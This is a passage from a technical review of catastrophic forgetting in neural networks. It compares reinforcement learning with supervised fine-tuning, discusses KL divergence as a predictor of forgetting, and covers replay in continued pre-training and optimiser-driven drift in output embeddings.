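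Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that familiar benchmarks have made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Some earlier evidence came from datasets published two to seven years before the model being tested. They tested models that read images and text on a sequence of five more recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the base model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability, both suggesting that the tasks were unfamiliar. With reinforcement learning and no replay, average accuracy fell from 70.1 per cent just after each task to 55.9 per cent at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning forgot less, but it still lost 14 points, compared with nearly zero on LIBERO. Reinforcement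 learning on the five tasks also lowered the average score on eleven general benchmarks from 59.5 to 50.9 per cent.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. The five tasks also differ greatly in subject and answer format, and Luo and colleagues used different models from those in the robot studies. Their result refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting, but it does not show how much forgetting increases as tasks get further from the pre-training data.

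Ramasesh and colleagues came closer to measuring familiarity in their image classifiers. They trained only a new output layer on frozen features and compared its accuracy with that of full fine-tuning. For photographs of pets, a ResNet101 scored 90 per cent with frozen features and 92 per cent with full fine-tuning. For house numbers it scored 38 and 90 per cent, so the pre-trained features helped little with reading digits. Larger models still forgot less when they learned the house numbers in two halves, and the same was true for clip art and car models. Size therefore helps on unfamiliar tasks too, although the measure sorts some datasets poorly. Cars count as unfamiliar and CIFAR-100 as familiar, yet the gap between the two scores is slightly larger for CIFAR-100.

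Those results concern forgetting between the two halves of a new dataset. The models lost much more of their pre-training ability, and the loss depended strongly on the new task. The largest vision transformer classified 47.7 per cent of ImageNet21k images correctly after pre-training, 43.0 per cent after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 30.2 per cent after fine-tuning on house numbers. For the largest ResNet, the corresponding figures were 44.6, 20.8 and 0.3 per cent. If Ramasesh and colleagues used the same settings as in their two-task experiments, the learning rate was two to three times higher for the house numbers, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that forgot little from one new task to the next could lose almost all of its pre-training ability.

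## How forgetting grows as training moves away from what the model would do

If familiar tasks cause little forgetting because they require only small changes to the model, the size of the change should predict how much the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose measuring this change by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from the answers it gave before, and they argue that forgetting depends on this distance. They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it usually moves these answers less.

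They measure the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. Let "old" be the model before training on the new task and "new" the model afterwards. KL(old‖new) is large if the new model almost never gives answers that the old one often gave. KL(new‖old) is large if the new model often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

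Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from KL(old‖new), averaged over prompts from the new task. Computing it requires no data from earlier tasks.

### The evidence in RL's Razor

In the language experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For supervised fine-tuning, R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and forgetting, so that the result would not depend on one badly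 chosen learning rate.

As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. Using a larger model did not prevent this. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities in reaching high accuracy in chemistry, although Ramasesh and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers forget less.

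The robot experiment trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in a simulator and measured forgetting by its success at opening and closing drawers. The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning came from a different robot policy. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skill than supervised fine-tuning did.

Training large models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version of the experiment. They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, the network could name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one supervised version, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another,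 they used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. With reinforcement learning, they rewarded any digit of the right parity.

Over roughly 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(old‖new), whichever method was used. In the toy network, a quadratic curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models R² was 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The looser fit could also mean that something besides KL affects forgetting in large models.

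The toy experiment also allowed them to compare KL with other possible predictors:

| Predictor of forgetting in the toy network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, with sensitive weights counted more | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
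| Plain sum of weight changes | 0.34 |

The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The change in weights, weighted by Fisher information, was a much worse predictor than either. Fisher information is the measure of sensitivity that Hu and colleagues used to explain low forgetting in robots.

Another test gives stronger evidence than a good fit that a change in KL causes forgetting. For the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the network's original probabilities. If a change in KL causes forgetting, supervised fine-tuning on those labels should cause even less of it than reinforcement learning, and it did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.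 In these experiments, forgetting depended more on the answers the model learned to give than on the training algorithm.

### Why training on the model's own answers stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways that could explain the smaller change. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on fixed answers from an outside source, and one method in each pair used negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL and less forgetting, so the source of the answers made the difference, not the negative examples.

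A small example shows why. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the old model gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. The other 0.89 goes to wrong answers. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, about 100 will be A and 10 will be B. If training rewards all of these equally and stops the model from giving the others, the simplest outcome is that A and B keep their ratio of ten to one and their probabilities rise until they sum to one. A then has 0.909 and B has 0.091. Both are about 9.09 times as likely as before, so

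$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \parallel \text{old}) = \log 9.09 = 2.21 \text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose that the training examples always give B. A model that fits them perfectly gives B a probability of 1, which is a change of $\log(1/0.01) = 4.61$ nats from the old model. The model is right every time in both cases, but the second change is more than twice as large. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to change the model this much, since examples that always gave A would change it by only 2.30 nats. But the person or model writing the examples usually doesn't know which correct answers the old model prefers.

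Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this under simplifying conditions. Policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, ends at the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) among all the policies that the model can represent and that are always right. In their experiments, however, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL in the opposite direction, KL(old‖new).

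The proof also assumes that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of real neural networks. Even in simple cases, its result holds only approximately. If a model has one adjustable score per answer, ordinary gradient steps raise A's share faster than B's, and training ends somewhere between the ten-to-one mixture and A alone. In the example, that would be a shift of between 2.21 and 2.30 nats from the original model, still far smaller than the shift to B.

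### The least possible cost of an unfamiliar task

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on how far any method must move the model. Let $p$ be the old model, $S$ the set of all correct answers to a question, and $p(S)$ the probability that the old model gives one of them. A new model $q$ that is always right puts all its probability on $S$. For any correct answer $y$, $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$, where $p(y \mid S)$ is the old probability of $y$ after rescaling the correct answers to sum to one. Putting this into the definition of KL gives

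$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p(y \mid S)} = -\log p(S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \parallel p(\cdot \mid S)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero if the new model keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. The smallest possible divergence from the old model for a new model that is always right is therefore $-\log p(S)$. In the example, $p(S)$ is 0.11 and the divergence is 2.21 nats, as before. The minimum is 0.69 nats if the old model is right half the time, and 13.8 nats if it is right once in a million attempts.

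So even the method that moves the model least must move it far if correct answers were very improbable to begin with. This is true of many unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that they should cause more forgetting even with on-policy reinforcement learning. This is an inference from the formula, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it by varying the original probability of success and measuring how forgetting changed.

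There is also a gap in the inference, because the limit applies to KL(new‖old) and the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new). The two behave differently when success is rare. KL(old‖new) is infinite if the new model never gives a wrong answer that the old one sometimes gave, so a fair comparison has to allow a few mistakes. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on the limits of self-distillation, contains the formula needed for this. If the new model is right with probability $\alpha$ and keeps the old proportions among both correct and wrong answers, then

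$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old} \parallel \text{new}) = p(S)\log\frac{p(S)}{\alpha} + \big(1-p(S)\big)\log\frac{1-p(S)}{1-\alpha},$$

and no other way of reaching the same success rate has a lower value. For a new model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the minimum in each direction is:

| Old model's chance of being right | KL(new‖old), nats | KL(old‖new), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
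| 11% | 2.13 | 3.75 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| One in a million | 13.62 | 4.61 |

Both minimums rise as the task becomes harder for the old model, but KL(old‖new) levels off at 4.61 nats while KL(new‖old) keeps growing. If KL(old‖new) determines forgetting, a task the old model solves once in a million attempts need not cause much more forgetting than one it solves once in a hundred, provided that training finds the closest solution. At one success in a million, however, reinforcement learning may find no correct answer to learn from.

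A model can also have a low chance of success simply because the format is unusual, as with the coding instruction of Wang and colleagues. The minimum KL(new‖old) is then large, but learning the format might affect very little else.

### Where the relation breaks down

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the proposed law on other tasks and found a much weaker relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general-knowledge questions and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in performance on tasks the models had not been trained on.

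The results of the main comparison agree with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 25.5 points from supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points and lost none on the other tasks. Reinforcement learning usually did just as well without a penalty for moving away from the initial model, so the penalty is not the main protection against forgetting. A simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each reward with those of other attempts, learned less but also caused little forgetting.

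They then estimated KL(old‖new) on 100 examples from each task's evaluation set, the same direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. In a straight-line fit this corresponds to an R² of only 0.27, compared with the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained for language models with a quadratic curve. A few extreme values are not the reason, since the correlation between the ranks of the published figures is almost the same, at 0.54. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen show the problem:

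| Training method | KL, general knowledge | Drop elsewhere, points | KL, Countdown | Drop elsewhere, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, model's own initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning on Countdown moved the model by a KL of 34.9 but lowered its scores on other tasks by less than a point, while supervised fine-tuning on its own general-knowledge answers moved it by only 3.0 and lowered them by 14 points. Answer length may explain some of this, because the KL for a whole answer adds up over its words. But even within a single task, a larger KL doesn't reliably mean more forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of supervised fine-tuning on two models and three tasks, and in four of these six cases the version with the larger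 KL caused less forgetting. Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the smallest drop every time, so KL separates it from supervised fine-tuning much better than it ranks the supervised methods.

The results of training on the model's own initial answers are especially hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the initial model and trained on the correct ones. In expectation, this target is the rescaled mixture of A and B from the earlier example, so it should cause the least forgetting. Yet the smaller Llama's instruction-following score changed by 52.4 with this method and by 2.6 with reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that five samples represent a whole distribution poorly, and repeated training on the same few answers makes the model far too confident in them. If so, training can move the model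 far from its initial distribution even when the target is close to that distribution on average.

When Chen and colleagues had the current model generate new answers at the start of every pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy it had reached with the larger model's answers. Generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than sampling at every step. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting when the answers were fixed, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy, even with more passes.

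### Distance from the model's own way of answering

Koh and colleagues tested many more datasets, fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on each of 23. Eighteen contained mathematics, and five contained code or general instruction data. They cut each dataset to 2.5 million answer tokens to equalize the amount of training text, and used LoRA and the same learning rate in every run. After training, they measured KL(new‖old), the reverse of the direction in the previous two studies, and the average change in score on five benchmarks outside mathematics.

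The rank correlation between KL and the change in score was −0.85. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, and it is −1 if a dataset with a larger KL always has a lower change in score. Forgetting counts here as a negative change in score, so a larger KL went with more forgetting, as in *RL's Razor*. This relation is stronger than the one Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because the model, training method and settings were the same throughout.

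The 23 datasets differ in many ways besides their distance from the model. Koh and colleagues avoided most of these other differences in an experiment that kept one set of mathematics problems and varied only the answers, from R1's full reasoning to Qwen's own solutions. As the answers came closer to Qwen's own writing, the model performed better at mathematics and kept more of its coding ability. Training on R1's full reasoning made the model worse at mathematics, even though the reasoning was good. R1's reasoning is also much longer than the other answers, which might account for some of the difference.

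These results suggest that rewriting the training examples in the model's own style could reduce forgetting. In self-distillation, the model uses a demonstration in its prompt to answer the question in its own way. That answer then guides the training of a copy that has not seen the demonstration. Koh and colleagues found that this works poorly in small models, whose rewritten answers were often wrong or left out the reasoning. They instead had a slightly larger model from the same family rewrite the demonstrations, discarded rewrites with wrong final answers, and used the rest for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

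Averaged over three model sizes and four sets of tasks, the scores were:

| | New tasks | 14 older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on original demonstrations | 52.2 | 40.5 |
| Self-distillation | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites by a slightly larger model | 56.4 | 41.7 |

The rewrites helped the models learn more and forget roughly half as much, although forgetting was modest with every method. Stronger models from newer or different families were worse rewriters on average, even in tool use, where their answers were more accurate. The student gave those answers a lower probability, which fits the view that distance from what the student would write matters. This method would be hard to rely on for a very unfamiliar task, because the slightly larger model must be able to produce a correct answer in a familiar style.

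Off-policy training can cause less forgetting than on-policy training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared them in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. Training on the student's current answers, the on-policy method, gave no consistent advantage. At the same learning rate, off-policy training caused less forgetting in nearly every comparison, though the learning rate had a larger effect. With one form of the training objective, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task about the same.

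Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces accuracy in supervised fine-tuning. The difference may arise because a teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word, so each example carries more information than a single written answer. In any case, a comparison between on-policy and off-policy training means little unless researchers tune the learning rate for both.

### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

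Researchers also use KL to describe each training method's objective, comparing the model with a target rather than the new model with the old one. As Wolfe explains, supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target‖model), called forward KL, which heavily penalises giving any training example a low probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), called reverse KL, which lets the model put most of its probability on some good answers and little on others. This might seem to make reinforcement learning worse at preserving old behaviour, since the model could abandon it.

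Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which one bell curve stood for old abilities and another for the new task. When the model was itself a single bell curve, forward KL did retain slightly more. By the time the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, had dropped by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL retained more. It moved the second curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while forward KL took probability away from the old curve and reduced the overlap by 0.12. The researchers think a real language model is more like the second case because it has many separate abilities.

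When Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from the model's second curve, however, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting of the old curve. This supports the idea that even on-policy learning can cause forgetting when the task is unfamiliar, but a simulation with two bell curves on a line can't show how unfamiliar a task must be before a language model starts to forget.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-curve picture into theorems. Let the model behave in its old way with probability $\beta$ and in the new way with probability $1-\beta$. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output and the model already knows both perfectly, so training only has to set $\beta$. If the data contain only the new behaviour, the forward KL is

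$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \parallel \text{model}) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

This is 0.69 nats when $\beta$ is one half, 0.11 when it is one tenth and zero when it is zero. Supervised fine-tuning therefore keeps lowering $\beta$ until the old behaviour has disappeared, even though the model still had a perfect copy of it. The same happens if the behaviours overlap. Any probability the model assigns to the old behaviour is unavailable for the new data.

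For reverse KL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use a target that contains the old behaviour with some chosen probability $\alpha$. The best model then has $\beta = \alpha$ and forgets nothing. But the forward KL target in this comparison leaves out the old behaviour. If replay makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the supervised training data, forward KL also has its minimum at $\beta = \lambda$. And if the reverse KL target contained only the new behaviour, its minimum would be at $\beta = 0$, as it is for forward KL without replay, because KL is zero only when the two distributions match. In this simple model, whether the old behaviour survives at the optimum depends on whether the target includes it.

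The KL penalty in reinforcement learning provides such a target, since it keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. However, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually protects old abilities just as well without the penalty, which this theory does not explain. The account in *RL's Razor* fits that result better, because reweighting the model's own answers keeps the model close to its earlier version even if the objective does not require it.

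The theorems also cover damage to the old behaviour itself, not only a fall in how often the model uses it. With reverse KL and a target that includes the old behaviour, the pressure to change an already correct old behaviour shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the centres of the old and new curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8. A new task that is very different from the old ones should therefore interfere with them less.

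This doesn't contradict the simulation in which distant tasks caused forgetting, because the theorem concerns the distance between old and new behaviour, while the simulation varied how far the model had to move to reach the new behaviour. An unfamiliar task can be far away in both senses. The theory also guarantees fast learning with reverse KL only if the model starts close to the solution, which is unlikely for such a task.

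According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, replay has a different role in reinforcement learning: it supplies examples of old behaviour that a training batch might otherwise lack once the model rarely produces them. If each sample has a 1 per cent chance of showing the old behaviour, a batch of 64 contains none of it about 53 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the batch comes from replay on average, this falls to about 2 per cent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how to weight the samples so that replay can supply these examples without changing what the model is learning to do.

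### Why the choice of prompts matters

All the KL measurements in *RL's Razor* use prompts from the new task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that the first can stand in for the second only if the new and old tasks are sufficiently alike. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses KL(old‖new) on prompts from the earlier task instead:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

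where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in words or word-pieces, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence for each of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 word-pieces and an average of 0.0001 nats, success on the old task can change by at most 7 percentage points. At 0.001 nats the limit is 22 points. This is a ceiling, so actual forgetting may be much smaller.

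*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise measures KL(old‖new) on the tasks the model is supposed to retain. The studies therefore differ both in direction and in the prompts they use:

| Source | Direction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, experiments | KL(old‖new) | New task |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, theorem | KL(new‖old) | New task |
| Chen and colleagues | KL(old‖new) | New task |
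| Luo and colleagues, limit on forgetting | KL(old‖new) | Earlier task |
| *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* | KL(old‖new) | Tasks to retain |

Koh and colleagues measured KL(new‖old), so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Shenfeld and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

The choice of prompts used to measure KL matters most for unfamiliar tasks. A large KL on the new task would be harmless if the model's answers to all other questions stayed the same. A model could also change little on the new task but a great deal on old ones, because both rely on the same weights. The penalty in the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models can fail to penalize this, since it applies KL(new‖old) to current prompts only. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on less familiar tasks, that penalty did not reduce forgetting and made the models learn less.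 Measuring KL on old tasks requires some of their prompts and a saved copy of the old model, but not the original training answers.

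## Training language models further on new languages and subjects

Continued pre-training means training a language model further on a large new text corpus, still with the original objective of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It allows the most direct comparison of near and far shifts, because researchers sometimes know the original corpus and can then measure the same prediction loss on old and new text. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.69 nats doubles the perplexity.

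### From English to English and from English to German

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues made this comparison with a 405-million-parameter model in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They first trained it on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

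Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* that the two English corpora, the Pile and SlimPajama, come from similar sources, so some text may appear in both. German is a much larger shift, though it isn't entirely new, since the Pile includes some multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

Developers usually raise the learning rate quickly at the start of pre-training and then lower it slowly. By the end, the rate is too low for the model to learn a new corpus well. Ibrahim and colleagues, who had lowered the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003, therefore raised it back to its maximum over the first 1 per cent of the new training steps and lowered it again along the same kind of curve. They also replaced some of the new text with old text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

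The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the second stage. Afterwards the losses were:

| Replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
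| Trained from scratch on both corpora | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Without replay, perplexity on the old text rose by about a third after SlimPajama and fourfold after German, even though the German stage was shorter. Replay helped in both cases and only slightly reduced performance on the new text, but German needed far more of it. Pile loss still rose more after German with 25 per cent replay (0.16) than after SlimPajama with 1 per cent (0.09). Hou and colleagues' description of the damage under this recipe as close to negligible is fair for the English shift, but not for German with a small amount of replay.

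The shifts to SlimPajama and to German look more alike when compared with models that never trained on the Pile. A model trained only on SlimPajama reached a Pile loss of 2.51, and one trained only on German reached 3.97. Training on the Pile first therefore lowered the loss by 0.34 nats in the English case and 1.80 in the German case. Continued training without replay removed 79 per cent of that benefit for SlimPajama and 77 per cent for German, so the model retained no larger a share of it under the SlimPajama shift. Its Pile loss was lower after SlimPajama because that dataset overlaps heavily with the Pile, and so works partly as replay. Each figure comes from a single run, so the close match between the percentages may be a coincidence.

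Some of the forgetting comes from raising the learning rate, not from the new data. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate but kept training on the Pile, the Pile loss still rose by up to 0.1 nats, compared with 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama. A constant low rate caused the least forgetting with both SlimPajama and German data, but the model also learned the least German. They propose a schedule that keeps a moderate rate across all corpora and lowers it only at the end, but they tested it only on successive portions of the same corpus.

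A larger model, with about 10 billion parameters, forgot slightly less. After training on SlimPajama without replay, its loss on the Pile rose by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.27 for the small model. With 5 per cent replay, the larger model's loss rose by 0.04 nats. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train the larger model on German, so their experiment can't show whether size helps more when the new data differ greatly from the old.

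They conclude that the recipe matches retraining from scratch with much less compute. For German with 25 per cent replay, the average of the two losses is 1.75 with both methods, but the continued model is worse on the Pile and better on German. On English benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 34.0 to 29.2 per cent after German training without replay, and to 32.5 per cent with 25 per cent replay. Most of the German benchmarks were too hard to give useful scores for a model of this size.

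### How later work changed the recipe

Developers soon used versions of this recipe at much larger scale. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with 30 per cent replay. It started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed, which avoided a sudden rise in the rate when training resumed. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of DeepSeek-V2's ability with ordinary language.

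The original recipe requires someone to fix the share of replay in advance, although the right share depends on how far the new text is from the old. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's own forgetting set it. At each step they draw a pool of old and new passages and give each passage $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is new,} \\ \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is old.} \end{cases}$$

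Here $\ell$ is the loss of the current model, of a specialist trained only on the new text, or of the original model. The score estimates how much the model still has to learn from a new passage, or how much it has forgotten about an old one. The model then trains on the higher-scoring half of the pool. All old passages score zero at first, so the model starts by training almost entirely on new text and replays more old text as it begins to forget.

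Thede and colleagues tested this on a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, for which they had the original pre-training data. On legal text, the model learned as much as with 10 per cent fixed replay, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 nats instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. On German, the method used 24 per cent replay overall, close to the 25 per cent that Ibrahim and colleagues had selected after trying several values. The model retained about as much as with 32 per cent fixed replay and learned more German. The method gave the most replay to the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay. However, it needs extra computing to train the specialist and score the passages.

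This method still needs the old text. The pre-training data for Qwen3.5 models is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data. This still reduced the rise in loss on general text, but the advantage over fixed replay on tests of the model's abilities was smaller. A model can also generate its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned, one after another, to add, reverse and sort three-digit numbers. It completely lost each earlier skill under ordinary training, but kept them when it also trained on generated examples of the old tasks. Those examples looked exactly like the original data, which is much easier to achieve for three-digit numbers than for a web corpus.

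### Words that the new text leaves out

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the part of a language model where forgetting happens when no old text is available. They trace much of it to the output layer, which stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary, called its output embedding. To predict the next token, the model turns the preceding text into a vector $h$, multiplies it by each token's embedding $w_t$ to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_t$. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the loss $L$ for each embedding is

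$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves the correct token's embedding towards $h$ and every other embedding away from it. A token that appears often in the text gets pushed both ways. A token that never appears only gets pushed away, which happens to many English words when a model trains on Korean.

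These pushes are tiny, because the model gives English words almost no probability in the middle of a Korean sentence. They would do little harm if the size of each step were proportional to the gradient. But the researchers used AdamW, a version of the common Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Leaving aside a small term that shrinks the weights,

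$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. If the gradient stays at the same value $g$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, so the step size is close to $\eta$ as long as $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. A constant gradient of $10^{-3}$ produces a step of almost $\eta$, and one of $10^{-7}$ still produces a step of $0.91\eta$. Gradients that keep changing sign average out in $\hat m$ and produce much smaller steps. The embeddings of absent words therefore move by nearly $\eta$ at each step, and the model becomes less likely to use those words even in English sentences where they are correct.

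To test this, Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and froze one group of weights at a time. They chose the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, then froze the same number of weights in the input embeddings or in the body of the network, which contains all the layers in between. The table shows how much of the forgetting each choice prevented:

| Model | Output embeddings | Body | Input embeddings | Weights frozen, millions |
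|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | 12.3% | shared with output | 110 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | 0.4% | −0.5% | 81 |
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 39 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | 4.4% | −1.0% | 177 |

Freezing these output weights did not reduce how much Korean the models learned, whereas freezing body weights with larger gradients did, by 9 to 41 per cent in the cases where it reduced learning more. This is good evidence that the drift causes forgetting, though half to two-thirds of the forgetting remained. A sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its normal learning rate, and freezing helped it only at a lower rate.

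Han and colleagues stopped the drift without freezing by raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer alone, which cuts the step for a gradient of $10^{-7}$ to about a thousandth of $\eta$. This removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, usually without slowing the learning of Korean. With Pythia-410M, however, two of six runs benefited little and learned less Korean. On OLMo-2-1B, forgetting fell from 0.400 to 0.228 nats with the higher $\epsilon$, to 0.246 with 1 per cent replay, and to 0.102 with both. Correcting the embeddings after training recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, apparently because other weights had already adapted to the drift.

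Another reason LoRA reduces forgetting in language models may be that it normally leaves the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues trained that layer alongside LoRA in Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting rose from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. They used a learning rate ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so the effect would probably be smaller at a lower rate.

If absent words cause forgetting, counting words before training should help estimate the risk. Han and colleagues calculate the share of positions in old text where the correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-1.4B, this share was 33.9 per cent with mathematics, where forgetting was 0.056 nats, compared with 55.9 per cent and 0.083 nats with code, and 63.2 per cent and 0.512 nats with Korean. The order was the same in two other models. But the share was only 7 points higher with Korean than with code, while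 forgetting was about six times as high, so missing words cannot fully explain the forgetting. The learning rate also varied between runs.

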